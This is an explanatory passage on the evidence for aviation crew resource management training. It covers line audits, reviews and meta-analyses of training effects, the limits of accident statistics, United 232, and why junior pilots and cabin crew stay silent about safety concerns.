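| B | 2.5 | 1.9 | 25% | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7% | 0.18 |

Observers recorded almost three times as many errors by crews at airline C as at airline A, but nearly the same number of errors with consequences. Crews at airline C may have been more careless but also better at catching their mistakes, or the observers there may have written down more trivial errors. Some of the same researchers observed at all three airlines, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

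### Continental before and after

Continental ran the first full audit of threats and errors in 1996. The audit found that crews had problems with checklists and that the airline had no clear guidance on when to abandon an approach. Committees from several departments worked on solutions, and every pilot took a one-day course that included the audit's findings.

ICAO gives before-and-after figures for an unnamed pioneering airline, apparently Continental. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of errors that crews trapped rose from 15 to 55 per cent. Checklist errors fell from 25 to 15 per cent, and the share of approaches that failed the stability criteria fell from 34.2 to 13.1 per cent. Klinect and colleagues quote a Continental manager as saying that a further audit in 2000 found 70 per cent fewer non-conforming approaches than in 1996.

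The improvement in approaches is the most convincing result. The 1998 audit used stricter criteria than the first, and the airline's flight data recordings, which do not depend on an observer's judgement, showed a similar improvement. The rise in trapped errors is weaker evidence, because an observer has to decide what the crew noticed. ICAO's figures also come from only about 100 flights.

The audits also cannot show how much the training contributed. Continental changed its checklists and set workable limits for approaches while teaching error management, and there was no similar airline without these changes to compare it with. When Helmreich and colleagues described a 70 per cent fall in unstable approaches at an unnamed airline, they credited new procedures rather than a course.

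### Do observed crews behave normally?

Klinect and colleagues worried that suspicious pilots would "fake good performance". The results suggest that many did not do so, or could not keep it up. Crews continued unstable approaches and deliberately broke rules with an observer sitting behind them. In four fleets at one airline, deliberate non-compliance made up 17 to 53 per cent of recorded errors.

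This does not prove that crews flew exactly as usual. They probably avoided some shortcuts while being watched, and those with the most to hide could refuse the observer. Both effects would make the recorded error rates too low.

The observers may be a bigger source of error. Joseph and Moulin argue that expert pilots tend to judge a crew by how they would have flown the aircraft themselves, and that observers mostly record what is easy to see. An observer can easily spot a missed checklist item but may not notice a pilot's mistaken belief about the aircraft's position. Audits found that only 2 per cent of errors occurred while crews taxied in and parked, and Joseph and Moulin suspect that tired observers had stopped paying close attention by then.

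Observers must also guess at intentions. A pilot who leaves out a checklist item may have forgotten it, skipped it to save time or never learned it properly. In the original scheme, these were three different kinds of error. Joseph and Moulin wanted observers to ask the crew afterwards, but LOSA's designers ruled this out because crews might feel examined and their explanations might bias the data. By 2006, Merritt and Klinect were sorting errors mainly into handling, procedures and communication, which takes less guesswork.

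It is harder to establish how closely observers agree. In at least one audit, researchers trained observers until their agreement reached 0.80 or higher, where 1 is perfect. But Joseph and Moulin found little published detail on how trainers calibrate observers, and Klinect and colleagues do not report how often two people watching the same flight would record the same errors. The airline's panel cannot make up for this missing information, because it can delete an error that the manuals do not support but cannot add one that the observer missed.

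An audit is therefore better at showing an airline where its crews often have trouble than at measuring exactly how often they make mistakes. It is also expensive. Joseph and Moulin put the cost at about €350,000, and an airline needs two audits to see whether anything has changed. The method still spread, and by 2005 people were adapting it for flight dispatch, apron work and air traffic control, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005).

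### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

Critics whom Pollitt and colleagues cite say that TEM assumes crews can identify threats and largely predict them. A crew can plan for a forecast storm but not for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined, and practice at listing likely threats may be little help when such a combination occurs.

TEM's developers already included unexpected threats in the 1999 model, and ICAO's manual accepts that crews cannot brief for them. Merritt and Klinect tell pilots to assume that something will go wrong, even though they can't know what or when, and to keep a "chronic unease" that helps them notice it. Their advice to recover first also works when the crew does not yet understand the problem.

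This answers the claim that the model leaves out surprises, but it does not show that the training prepares crews for them. Even if pilots stay uneasy, an airline still has to teach them what to do in the first confused seconds of a surprise. Audits of a few hundred ordinary flights are also unlikely to include many of the rare events that would show whether pilots can do it.

Since Europe added resilience and startle to its CRM requirements in 2015, training has focused more on adapting to the unexpected. Some airlines teach pilots a breathing technique for recovering from a startle before they act. Researchers also recommend varying simulator exercises so crews cannot predict them. Pollitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that crews learn to follow procedures in fixed scenarios, but learn to look for other solutions in varied ones and then perform better when something unexpected happens.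 They present varied training as an addition to standard procedures, which crews still need.

Airlines are also moving towards evidence-based training. Each airline chooses exercises to suit its own kind of flying and updates them using LOSA findings, incident reports and training records, rather than giving every crew the same ones. If an audit finds that crews struggle with late runway changes, the next simulator session can include one. Instructors assess general competencies, such as communication and problem-solving, that pilots can use even in emergencies they have never practised.

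Pollitt and colleagues find the results uneven. Resilience is abstract and hard to teach, and regulators have tended to add new topics after accidents without rethinking the whole course. Much of the teaching still treats people mainly as a source of error. The alternative, known as Safety-II, is to treat them as the reason most flights go well and study how they adapt.

LOSA's designers also wanted to collect examples of crews doing well, but Joseph and Moulin found counts of errors and no examples of good practice in the published results. Some airlines now look for such examples directly. American Airlines (2021) describes the second phase of its Learning and Improvement Team, which studies what goes well on its flights and why.

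## Does the training make flying safer?

Nobody has shown that the training makes flying safer, and probably nobody ever will from accident statistics. There is good evidence that pilots like the training and that it changes what they think about working in a crew, but weaker evidence that it changes what they do.

Researchers usually sort the evidence by a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for judging any kind of training. The Kirkpatrick levels are:

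1. Reactions: whether trainees liked the course and found it useful.
2. Learning: whether their attitudes changed and their knowledge grew.
3. Behaviour: whether they work differently on the job, or in a realistic simulation of it.
4. Results: whether the organisation gets the benefit it wanted, which for an airline means fewer accidents.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A first officer may enjoy a seminar on graded assertiveness, recite its steps a month later, and still say nothing when the captain flies too low. Speaking up may not prevent an accident either, if the captain ignores the warning.

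### What the reviews found

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not tell whether flying had become safer. Many of the evaluations also did not measure several of these outcomes together, which makes it hard to know whether the pilots who learned most were the ones who changed their behaviour.

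*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), by Salas and three co-authors, covered a further 28 accounts, this time including medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was as uncertain as before. Results varied within industries as well as between them, so the industries that had only recently adopted the training could not alone explain the mixed findings.

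Neither review measured how large the effects were. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) tried to do so with a meta-analysis, which combines the numbers from separate studies. It included the 16 evaluations that met its criteria, and called for researchers to be more rigorous about the data they publish, because nobody can calculate the size of an effect without the right figures.

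An effect size puts results from different tests and rating scales on a common footing. A widely used one is d:

d = (average score of trained group − average score of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a test is about ten points and the trained group averages five points more than the untrained group, d is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee outscores about 69 per cent of untrained people when d is 0.5, and about 79 per cent when d is 0.8.

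O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Trainees' reactions averaged 4 on a five-point scale. The researchers called these findings encouraging, but the meta-analysis included only 16 studies, and the large effect on behaviour does not fit easily with the mixed results in the 2006 review. The meta-analysis did not cover accidents, so it provides no evidence on the fourth level.

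### Before and after the course

Many evaluations question the same people before and after the course, with no untrained group for comparison. *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990) describes the largest early collection of these, from a project by NASA and the University of Texas. The questionnaire asked about communication, the captain's responsibilities, and the pilot's limits under stress and fatigue. After a first course, average attitudes improved markedly on all three.

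Pilots who have just attended a seminar know which answers the instructors hope for, and the researchers warned that pilots might agree with a new idea without keeping it. They still had some reason to think the answers mattered. In an earlier study, specially trained check airmen identified pilots who managed a cockpit well or badly, and the questionnaire answers alone were enough to place more than 90 per cent of those pilots in the right group. Attitudes are therefore a useful sign of how a pilot behaves, but changing a pilot's answers won't necessarily change the behaviour.

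Evidence about crews' behaviour comes from observers in the simulator and on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues wrote in 1999 that line audits had shown the desired changes where airlines combined the seminar with LOFT and regular refreshers. But the 1990 paper reports that at one organisation, observers rated trained crews significantly lower than untrained ones. Many of the LOFT instructors there apparently disagreed with the seminar's content, and the organisation had given no guidance on assessing teamwork during checks on ordinary flights. Examiners may therefore have taught pilots the opposite of what they had learned in the seminar.

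The ratings can mislead too. At an organisation that had trained its evaluators less systematically, a third of them used only "average" and "above average", and one gave all 32 of his crews the same middle mark. Such ratings could miss a real improvement. Crews' ratings of themselves were not a reliable substitute, because they were higher than observers' ratings and agreed poorly with them.

### The US Navy's mishaps

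The US Navy and Marine Corps have taught CRM since the late 1980s. Each year, every naval aviator must have ground training and a CRM evaluation in flight or in a simulator, so the Navy seems a good place to look for an effect on accidents. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, examined the programme at every Kirkpatrick level except behaviour.

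The evidence on reactions comes from 51,570 responses, collected from 2000 to 2008, to a single survey statement that the squadron's CRM programme was helping to improve performance and safety. About 83 per cent of the responses agreed, but 85 per cent of responses across all the survey's statements were positive, so the figure does not show particular enthusiasm for CRM. The change over time is more informative. In the early 2000s, crews of fighters and other tactical aircraft, some of whom fly alone, viewed the programme less favourably than other crews did. They largely caught up after the Navy adapted the course to their kind of flying.

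To test learning, the researchers gave a short multiple-choice test to 172 aviators who had not prepared for it. The average score was 73 per cent, but nearly half got the question on situation awareness wrong, and nearly half missed the one on decision making. The researchers also collected attitude questionnaires (553 according to the paper's abstract, 526 according to its description of the method). The aviators favoured open communication and assertiveness. They also tended to believe that they were as effective in an emergency as on a normal day, though they recognised that other people were not. These results can't show what the course added, because nobody had tested the aviators before their training and the Navy had no untrained aviators to compare them with.

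The last part of the study covered 238 serious mishaps involving helicopters and tactical aircraft in fiscal years 1997 to 2007. Each had killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed the aircraft, or caused more than a million dollars in damage. CRM failures contributed to 69 per cent of them.

O'Connor and colleagues tested whether the yearly number of mishaps varied more than chance would explain. They simulated the eleven years 10,000 times with a constant mishap rate and compared the spread of the simulated yearly totals with the real spread. The real spread was within the range expected by chance, both for all mishaps and for those that involved CRM failures. They concluded that they lacked evidence that the training was affecting the mishap rate.

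Their test could hardly have found such an effect, because the Navy required the training in all eleven of those years and the basic instruction changed little. If CRM had been preventing a third of all mishaps since 1990, the rate from 1997 to 2007 would have been just as flat. The test could detect whether the training was getting better or worse, or whether something else had changed, but not how many aircraft the Navy would have lost without it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group. They also point out that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed the kind of flying crews practised, and that the Navy was bringing in new aircraft.

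Two older Navy studies, which O'Connor and colleagues summarise, reached opposite conclusions. Alkov and Gaynor reported in 1991 that the rate of mishaps from aircrew error had fallen. Wiegmann and Shappell concluded in 1999 that the training had made no difference. They found a CRM failure in 56 per cent of mishaps from 1990 to 1996, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier count for 1986 to 1990. They blamed the Navy for not adapting the course to each type of flying.

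The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Alkov and Gaynor reported a rate, while Wiegmann and Shappell relied on a share, which can rise even when crews are no worse. Suppose that 56 of 100 mishaps involve a CRM failure. If better maintenance then cuts the other 44 to 25, the share with a CRM failure rises to 69 per cent, although crews have failed as often as before. Investigators who have learned about CRM may also be quicker to find failures of it.

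A later review of 27 studies of military training tentatively concluded that CRM had reduced mishaps, but the cross-industry reviews found too little evidence to support that conclusion.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

Accidents are so rare that a single one changes an airline's accident rate greatly. For this reason, Helmreich and colleagues, in their 1990 paper, called it "not a valid claim" when some early enthusiasts credited the training for a fall in accident rates at airlines that had introduced it.

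A hypothetical airline with 500,000 flights a year and an average of one accident per million flights should expect two accidents in four years. It has about a 14 per cent chance of having none by luck alone. If many such airlines introduced a course that had no effect, about one in seven would still have no accidents in the next four years.

A proper trial would compare a group of flights with trained crews and a group with untrained ones. The number of flights needed in each group is approximately:

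n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the accident rates without and with the training. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is there. Suppose the training cuts the rate by a quarter, from 1 accident per million flights to 0.75:

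n = 7.84 × 0.00000175 ÷ 0.00000025² ≈ 220 million flights

The untrained crews would have about 220 accidents and the trained crews about 165. With fewer flights, a 25% difference would be too hard to distinguish from chance.

Airlines worldwide made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents (IATA, 2026). The trial's two groups together would therefore need more than eleven years of the world's airline traffic, with half of the crews untrained throughout. At the actual 2025 rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights, the trial would take between eight and nine years.

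Even this estimate is optimistic, because crew training cannot prevent every kind of accident. If it affected only half of all accidents and cut those by a quarter, the total would fall by an eighth. Each group would then need about 940 million flights, and the trial would last nearly half a century.

A study would need only about 47 million flights in each group to detect a very large effect, such as a halving of the accident rate. But airlines whose regulators require the training no longer have untrained crews to compare. Comparing today's accident rate with that of the 1970s does not help much either, because terrain warning systems, better simulators and more reliable engines arrived over the same decades.

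Trials that measure common events instead of crashes need far smaller samples. If 5 per cent of approaches are unstable, as in the audits of ordinary flights, a trial could detect a one-quarter reduction with about 4,200 flights in each group. The researchers would then have to assume, reasonably, that fewer unstable approaches mean fewer crashes. Incident reports are a poorer substitute because pilots choose whether to file them, and a course that teaches crews to recognise poor coordination may increase the number of reports even as coordination improves.

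### What United 232 can prove

Because the statistics are of so little use, supporters of the training often cite a single flight. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet on the way from Denver to Chicago. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and the pilots lost the use of every flight control.

Captain Al Haynes and his crew found they could steer crudely by giving more power to one wing engine than to the other. Dennis Fitch, a United DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help, and Haynes put him in charge of the throttles. The others dealt with the radio, the airline's maintenance staff and the preparations for landing. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft hit the ground at the airport in Sioux City, Iowa, broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

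Haynes gave much of the credit to United's CRM course, and the NTSB also saw the crew's teamwork as a sign of the training's value. During the investigation, other DC-10 pilots tried to fly a simulation of the damaged aircraft. The NTSB concluded from their attempts that touching down at a chosen place and speed was largely a matter of chance.

At Sioux City, a captain took suggestions from everyone in the cockpit, including a man who had walked in from the cabin, and stayed in command through an emergency that no checklist covered. This one case proves that consultation can work in a crisis, and it gives instructors a detailed example of how to divide the work.

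Haynes's case cannot prove that the course made the difference, because nobody knows what he would have done without it. He may have been the kind of captain who always asked for help. He also credited luck for part of the reason so many people lived: it was daylight, the weather was good, and an instructor on that type of aircraft happened to be aboard.

The emergency also tested only part of what CRM teaches. Everyone in the cockpit knew within moments that the aircraft was in grave danger, so no junior pilot had to notice a hidden problem and persuade a confident captain that it was real. That had been the difficulty at Portland eleven years earlier. A fair count would have to include the failures. In one 2009 crash, long after the training had become compulsory, a first officer did not press the captain about a troubled approach.

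### Pilots who reject it, and lessons that fade

Some pilots finish the course liking its ideas less than when they started, a change that average scores don't show. Researchers call this a boomerang. The 1990 paper by Helmreich and colleagues gives the share of trainees whose attitudes fell this way on each part of the questionnaire.

| Attitude | Airline (1,371 trainees) | US Air Force transport crews (882 trainees) |
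|---|---:|---:|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Recognising the effects of stress | 14.9% | 16.8% |

Some of these boomerangs may be noise, since people who answer a questionnaire twice rarely give identical answers. But noise probably doesn't explain all of them, because the same trainees found the course less useful than others did and said they were less likely to change how they flew.

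Helmreich and Wilhelm (1991) concluded in *Outcomes of Crew Resource Management Training* that the reaction came from trainees' personalities and the mood of their class. Personality seems to matter in the cockpit too. In a NASA simulator study of 23 crews, crews performed best when their captains combined drive with sensitivity to other people, much as Helmreich had predicted at the 1979 workshop. A few days of training are unlikely to give a captain either trait.

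Who the boomerangs are matters more than how many there are. The researchers feared that the pilots who reject the training might be the ones who work worst with a crew. Suppose 5 per cent of captains reject it and they account for 30 per cent of the accidents that better teamwork could prevent. A course that halved the risk among the other captains would cut those accidents by 35 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would achieve if everyone accepted it. An evaluation of average attitudes would still show excellent results and miss the problem, because so few captains reject the training.

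Attitudes also fade among pilots who accepted the training at first, even with refresher courses. Helmreich and colleagues showed this with figures from two major US airlines, but could only guess at the causes. They suspected the broadening of the courses, a lack of support from managers, and a lack of reinforcement from check airmen.

The Navy's surveys found no such decline between 2000 and 2008. But they measured what aviators thought of the programme, not whether they still held its ideas, and they did not follow the same people from year to year. The earlier Navy studies had tested aviators only straight after the training, when its effect is probably strongest, so their effect sizes are weak evidence of how a pilot will behave on a flight ten months later.

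### Old evidence, new courses

Pilots today may also receive different training from what researchers tested. Pollitt and colleagues report a complaint within the industry that CRM has often become a "checkbox" exercise that airlines run to satisfy the regulator.

In *What Happened to Crew Resource Management?*, Forrest (2018) describes an instructor who sets aside half an hour of a course lasting several days, plays an old presentation about the Portland or Everglades crash that the class has seen before, and perhaps goes for coffee. Online, pilots may attend a live class with their cameras off, so the instructor cannot tell whether they are paying attention. Forrest contrasts this with the courses companies used to book for their pilots, which included group discussion and exercises and took 16 hours at first and 8 hours for each refresher.

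Forrest is a pilot who once managed CRM courses for a commercial training company, and the article is an opinion piece. Neither the article nor the 2026 review gives the number of airlines that train this way. Forrest accepts that online courses can teach the theory behind situation awareness and decision making, but not the teamwork.

If the complaint is even partly right, the published results are hard to apply to other courses. A study of pilots who spent days in a seminar and then flew a full simulated trip does not show that a slide show works. Course length and content varied even among the Navy studies, one of which tested five hours of training on communication and assertiveness.

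New evaluations could show which formats still work, but there are few. Pollitt and colleagues rely mainly on the 2006 and 2008 reviews to assess whether CRM works, and they see little sign that researchers have answered the calls for more rigorous studies. They want evaluators to measure behaviour and longer-term outcomes as well as trainees' satisfaction.

An airline could test this without leaving anyone untrained by randomly assigning half of its crews to an online course and the other half to a seminar with simulator practice. Six months later, observers who did not know which course each crew had taken could count how often a pilot challenged a deviation and how often the other pilot corrected it. The airline would learn whether the more expensive course changes what crews do, and it would need thousands of flights instead of hundreds of millions.

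## Why do some junior pilots still keep silent?

Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote of ETH Zurich asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline how often they spoke up about safety concerns. *Silence that may kill* (2012) reports that crew members kept quiet about half the times they could have raised a concern, even though airlines had been teaching crews to speak up for about thirty years. According to HuffPost, the airline had a good safety record and trained its crews better than most, so unusually poor training probably does not explain the result.

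The participants rated how often they had spoken up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They then recalled one occasion when they had kept quiet and gave their reasons, often more than one. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a collection of readings, reprints the results by rank. A purser is the flight attendant in charge of the cabin.

| | Captains (261) | First officers (334) | Pursers (307) | Flight attendants (849) |
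|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average speaking-up score | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| *Reasons for keeping quiet* | | | | |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Lack of experience | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
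| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |

First officers kept silent more out of worry about their relationship with the captain than out of fear of punishment. Two pilots sit side by side for hours and depend on each other's cooperation, so a first officer has good reason to avoid a quarrel. Captains gave worry about relationships as a reason for silence even more often, although nobody on board outranks them.

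Only 11 per cent of first officers named the difference in status as a reason for keeping silent, but it may explain some of the other reasons they gave. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) argues that a first officer's silence comes from the same social process that gives high-status people more influence in other groups, not from a weak personality or a lack of skill. If so, hiring bolder first officers could still leave an airline with much of the problem.

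Of the reasons in the table, lack of experience comes closest to doubting one's own judgement. The survey probably understates such doubt, because a first officer who decides that the captain must be right may not remember this as keeping quiet. Doubt can also delay a warning. In the report that Foushee described, the copilot who watched the captain climb through 21,000 feet blamed a habit of double-checking before saying anything.

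Cabin crew were much more afraid of punishment. Their silence can matter as much as a pilot's. In January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth, England, after the pilots shut down the wrong engine. Investigators quoted by HuffPost said that cabin crew who had seen the trouble in the other engine could have prevented the accident by taking "some initiative". Their silence does not show that they were afraid, since they may have assumed that the pilots knew.

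Pilots can also fear their employer, and a friendly captain can't do much about that. In a Ghent University survey of European pilots, about 30 per cent said they were sometimes reluctant to take safety decisions because doing so might harm their careers. More than half did not feel able to change management's instructions on safety grounds, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europe’s air safety at risk amid cost-cutting and staff pressures, study warns*.

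### Hints, commands and what works

A first officer can also speak up so mildly that the captain misses the point. Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA studied how pilots word a correction. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* describes an experiment with 69 captains and 88 first officers from three US airlines. Each pilot read eight short accounts of a colleague's mistake and wrote what they would say to correct it.

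In one account, captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted when the other pilot was flying towards thunderstorms 25 miles ahead. A command would be "Turn 30° right." A hint would be "That return at 25 miles looks mean," where a return is an echo on the weather radar. Fischer reports in *Variation in Crew Communication* that commands made up 36 per cent of captains' requests but only 10 per cent of first officers'.

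Captains and first officers both became more direct as the danger increased, but first officers still hinted more often than they did anything else. In dangerous situations, first officers were also less direct about mistakes that would badly embarrass the captain than about minor oversights.

Fischer also compared 28 women pilots with men of similar experience. Rank, not gender, determined how forcefully a pilot made a request. The women, especially the captains, were more likely than the men to give a reason for a direct request.

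To test which wordings work, Fischer asked another 63 pilots to rate example messages. Captains rated them as messages from first officers, and first officers rated the same ones as messages from captains. Even when the danger was high, both ranks thought commands were less effective than statements of what the crew had to do, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now." Naming the problem as well made a message seem more effective but no more direct. A first officer might therefore say, "There's a storm 25 miles ahead. We need to turn right now." The assertion step in the CAA's ladder of graded assertiveness has the same two parts.

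The pilots rated hints highly too, but this does not show that hinting is safe. They were reading at a desk and already knew about the storm from the account. A captain who has not noticed the storm, or who is busy with something else, has to work out what the hint means. Even a clear statement of the problem can fail, as Mendenhall's fuel warning did at Portland. The experiment shows which words pilots find acceptable, but it did not test which words would get through to a preoccupied captain.

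### Assertiveness and psychological safety

A first officer may know what to say and still judge it unwise to speak. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a decision, without being punished. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School is the researcher most closely associated with the idea.

A first officer can learn assertiveness and take it from one cockpit to the next, but psychological safety differs from crew to crew and depends largely on the captain. The same first officer may therefore challenge one captain and stay silent with another.

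*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020), a study of 1,490 aircrew at a European airline, found that crew members who thought their leader welcomed their contributions felt psychologically safer, and that those who felt safer spoke up more. Feeling safe also partly explained why people of higher status spoke up more than their juniors. These are links between people's perceptions, so they don't prove that captains who become more welcoming will hear more warnings. People who speak up readily may also view their leaders more favourably.

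Whether pursers raised concerns with the cockpit depended on how safe they felt among their own cabin crew. How welcoming the captain was made no measurable difference. An airline that wants warnings to reach the cockpit may therefore need to train pursers as well as captains to lead.

American research also points to the captain's influence. Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 822 pilots for *The Persistence of Safety Silence*. Two-thirds reported that, when flying as first officer, they hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year. Most of the captains and first officers surveyed thought that the captain sets the tone of a cockpit's "microculture", the paper's term for the atmosphere in a particular cockpit. First officers described captains who micromanaged them or made demeaning remarks. They felt safer with captains who asked for feedback and admitted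 they could be wrong.

A pilot who hesitates may still speak up, and a short-haul first officer may make several hundred flights a year, so even ten hesitations would affect only a few per cent of flights. But crews seldom need a challenge that changes the outcome, and nobody can tell in advance which flight will need one.

Kimberly Perkins, an airline pilot who led this research, presented further survey results at an industry forum. AIN's *ACSF Forum Highlights Good Work Culture* (2022) reports that 93 per cent of first officers sometimes or always felt they had to adapt to the captain's style. Three-quarters had hesitated to share a safety concern because of cockpit culture, and 57 per cent had felt silenced after raising one. More assertiveness training would not have helped this last group much, since they had already spoken up, and feeling silenced may have taught them that speaking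 up was futile.

Airline pilots often meet their colleagues for the first time shortly before a flight, so a captain has little time to show that questions are welcome. Drawing on interviews with pilots, Perkins (2024) stresses the need to set the right tone quickly in *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, and recommends small talk and a willingness to show vulnerability. Pete Legg, a former airline captain who now runs training at a flight school in England, used his departure briefing to set that tone. He told Wise (2025), in *Can Nathan Fielder Save You From Dying in a Plane Crash?*, that he asked first officers to mention anything they did not understand or like, because "if something goes wrong, we die together".

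The interviews and Legg's example make it plausible that the first few minutes matter, but neither provides a comparison between crews with and without such a briefing. Perkins also tested a lecture on psychological safety and related skills, in research involving 1,600 pilots from a US airline. Pilots valued these skills more highly afterwards, but this does not show that their behaviour changed.

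CRM has mostly taught assertiveness. Early courses also tried to make captains less authoritarian, but captains often got general advice about leadership, while first officers got phrases to memorise and practise. The seven skills that the US armed forces have taught since the 1990s include assertiveness and leadership, but not psychological safety. Pollitt and colleagues list Edmondson's work among the research that does not always reach airline training, and Perkins and colleagues conclude that CRM does not give captains adequate tools to make a cockpit psychologically safe.

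Geraghty, in *Crew Resource Mgmt*, argues the opposite, that CRM put psychological safety into practice decades before the term existed by tackling the authority gradient. That describes CRM's aims fairly, but it is less convincing as a description of the training, since a captain can take a course on approachability without ever practising how to answer an unwelcome challenge.

### When the captain hears and carries on

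Cockpit voice recorders capture what crews said, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone in the cockpit had raised a hazard in all but two. The paper concludes that nobody should assume accidents happen because crews fail to speak up.

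But the researchers counted any remark that raised a danger as speaking up, whether it came from a captain or a junior, and no matter how late. One of their examples is Beebe's remark at Portland, "We can't make anything", after which the captain told him to declare a mayday. They put the captain's reply in their best category of listening, "immediate action", although the engines were already failing. So crews could count as speaking up in nearly every accident even if they had kept quiet while there was still time to prevent it.

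The study is more useful for showing how crews responded to warnings. On Kalitta Flight 808, which stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about the falling airspeed while the rest of the crew looked for a strobe light near the runway. After one warning, the captain asked, "Where's the strobe?" In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. In 82, every response was favourable, so poor listening cannot explain those crashes either.

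Crews whose members listened badly also raised fewer concerns. This fits what some first officers told Bienefeld and Grote, that speaking up was futile. But listening accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between transcripts in the number of concerns raised.

Noort and colleagues expected crews to raise more concerns after airlines introduced CRM in the early 1980s, but the accident transcripts show fewer. One possible reason is that captains began to respond to the first warning, so junior pilots no longer had to repeat it. Another is that more of the crews who spoke up avoided an accident and so left no transcript. The researchers could not test either explanation because they had no recordings from normal flights or near misses.

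### *The Rehearsal* and the replies

In 2025 the second season of *The Rehearsal*, an HBO series by the comedian Nathan Fielder, brought the problem to a much larger audience. Fielder used actors to re-enact crashes from cockpit transcripts, and argued that first officers still see captains make mistakes and fail to challenge them. The Daily Beast's *Nathan Fielder’s ‘The Rehearsal’ Freaks Viewers Out About Plane Crashes* quotes him as saying that the first officer "doesn't have the ability to speak up about it". He proposed that pilots rehearse these conversations.

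The NTSB had asked for much the same thing after the 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain about a troubled approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Board also wanted the exercises to teach captains to lead in a way that supports challenges from first officers, so it was asking for both assertiveness and psychological safety. Wise reports that the FAA declined.

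The FAA told CNN it already requires communication training for all airline crews. It also said it "isn't seeing the data that supports the show's central claim", according to the Washington Examiner's *Comedian Nathan Fielder spars with FAA over show’s hypothesis of pilot communication*. Fielder, who had qualified to fly the Boeing 737 while making the series, called this "dumb". According to The Independent, he described his own training as a PowerPoint slide telling co-pilots to speak up, with some talk of past crashes but nothing to make it "stick emotionally".

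Pilots disagreed about the series. In *Safety in satire*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Chad Jones objects that many of the crashes involved foreign airlines whose crews the FAA does not regulate, and calls the single slide an exaggeration. Jones also notes that 68 of 419 US airline accidents from 2008 to 2014 (16 per cent) involved a problem with an action or decision. But that category includes doing things in the wrong order, so it does not measure how often a first officer kept quiet. Jones still thinks Fielder is right to ask whether pilots apply their classroom training outside the classroom.

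Others thought that the series had found a real problem. Perkins told Wise that the industry still does not train pilots for this effectively, and recommended role-play. Rick Solan, a retired captain, described a takeoff from Tokyo about seven years earlier. A first officer kept objecting that the captain's power setting was unsafe and illegal, and the captain threw a book of flight charts at the first officer's head. Although the first officer had been very assertive, the aircraft took off at the captain's setting.

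Noort told Wise that between a quarter and a half of fatal crashes involve a failure of communication within the crew. This conflicts less with the FAA's statement than it seems to, because Noort's transcripts come from airlines in 42 countries over more than half a century, while US airlines had gone more than a decade without a fatal crash when Fielder began work on the season. Fatal crashes in the US are too rare to show whether silence is still dangerous in American cockpits or whether the training has solved the problem. Perkins's surveys suggest that it has not.

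European regulators already require trainee airline pilots to take a course in working as a two-pilot crew. At Legg's school, the course takes 20 hours in the classroom and 40 in a simulator, where students practise the kind of exchange that Fielder wanted American pilots to rehearse. But the first officers in Bienefeld and Grote's study flew for a European airline, and they reported speaking up less than a third of the time.

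Wise sees the same kind of failure in the collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. He writes that the helicopter's instructor told the pilot at the controls to move left, towards the riverbank, and that she did not. The case fits Fielder's argument poorly, because the instructor was supervising the flight and did speak. He had also told the controller that he had the airliner in sight, so he may not have realised how urgent his instruction was.

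## Does national culture affect cockpit safety?

First officers keep quiet even at a European airline that trains its crews well, so deference to captains is not limited to one part of the world, though it may be stronger in some countries than in others. Researchers who study this usually start from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared survey answers from IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. Hofstede and his colleagues have since scored almost 80 countries.

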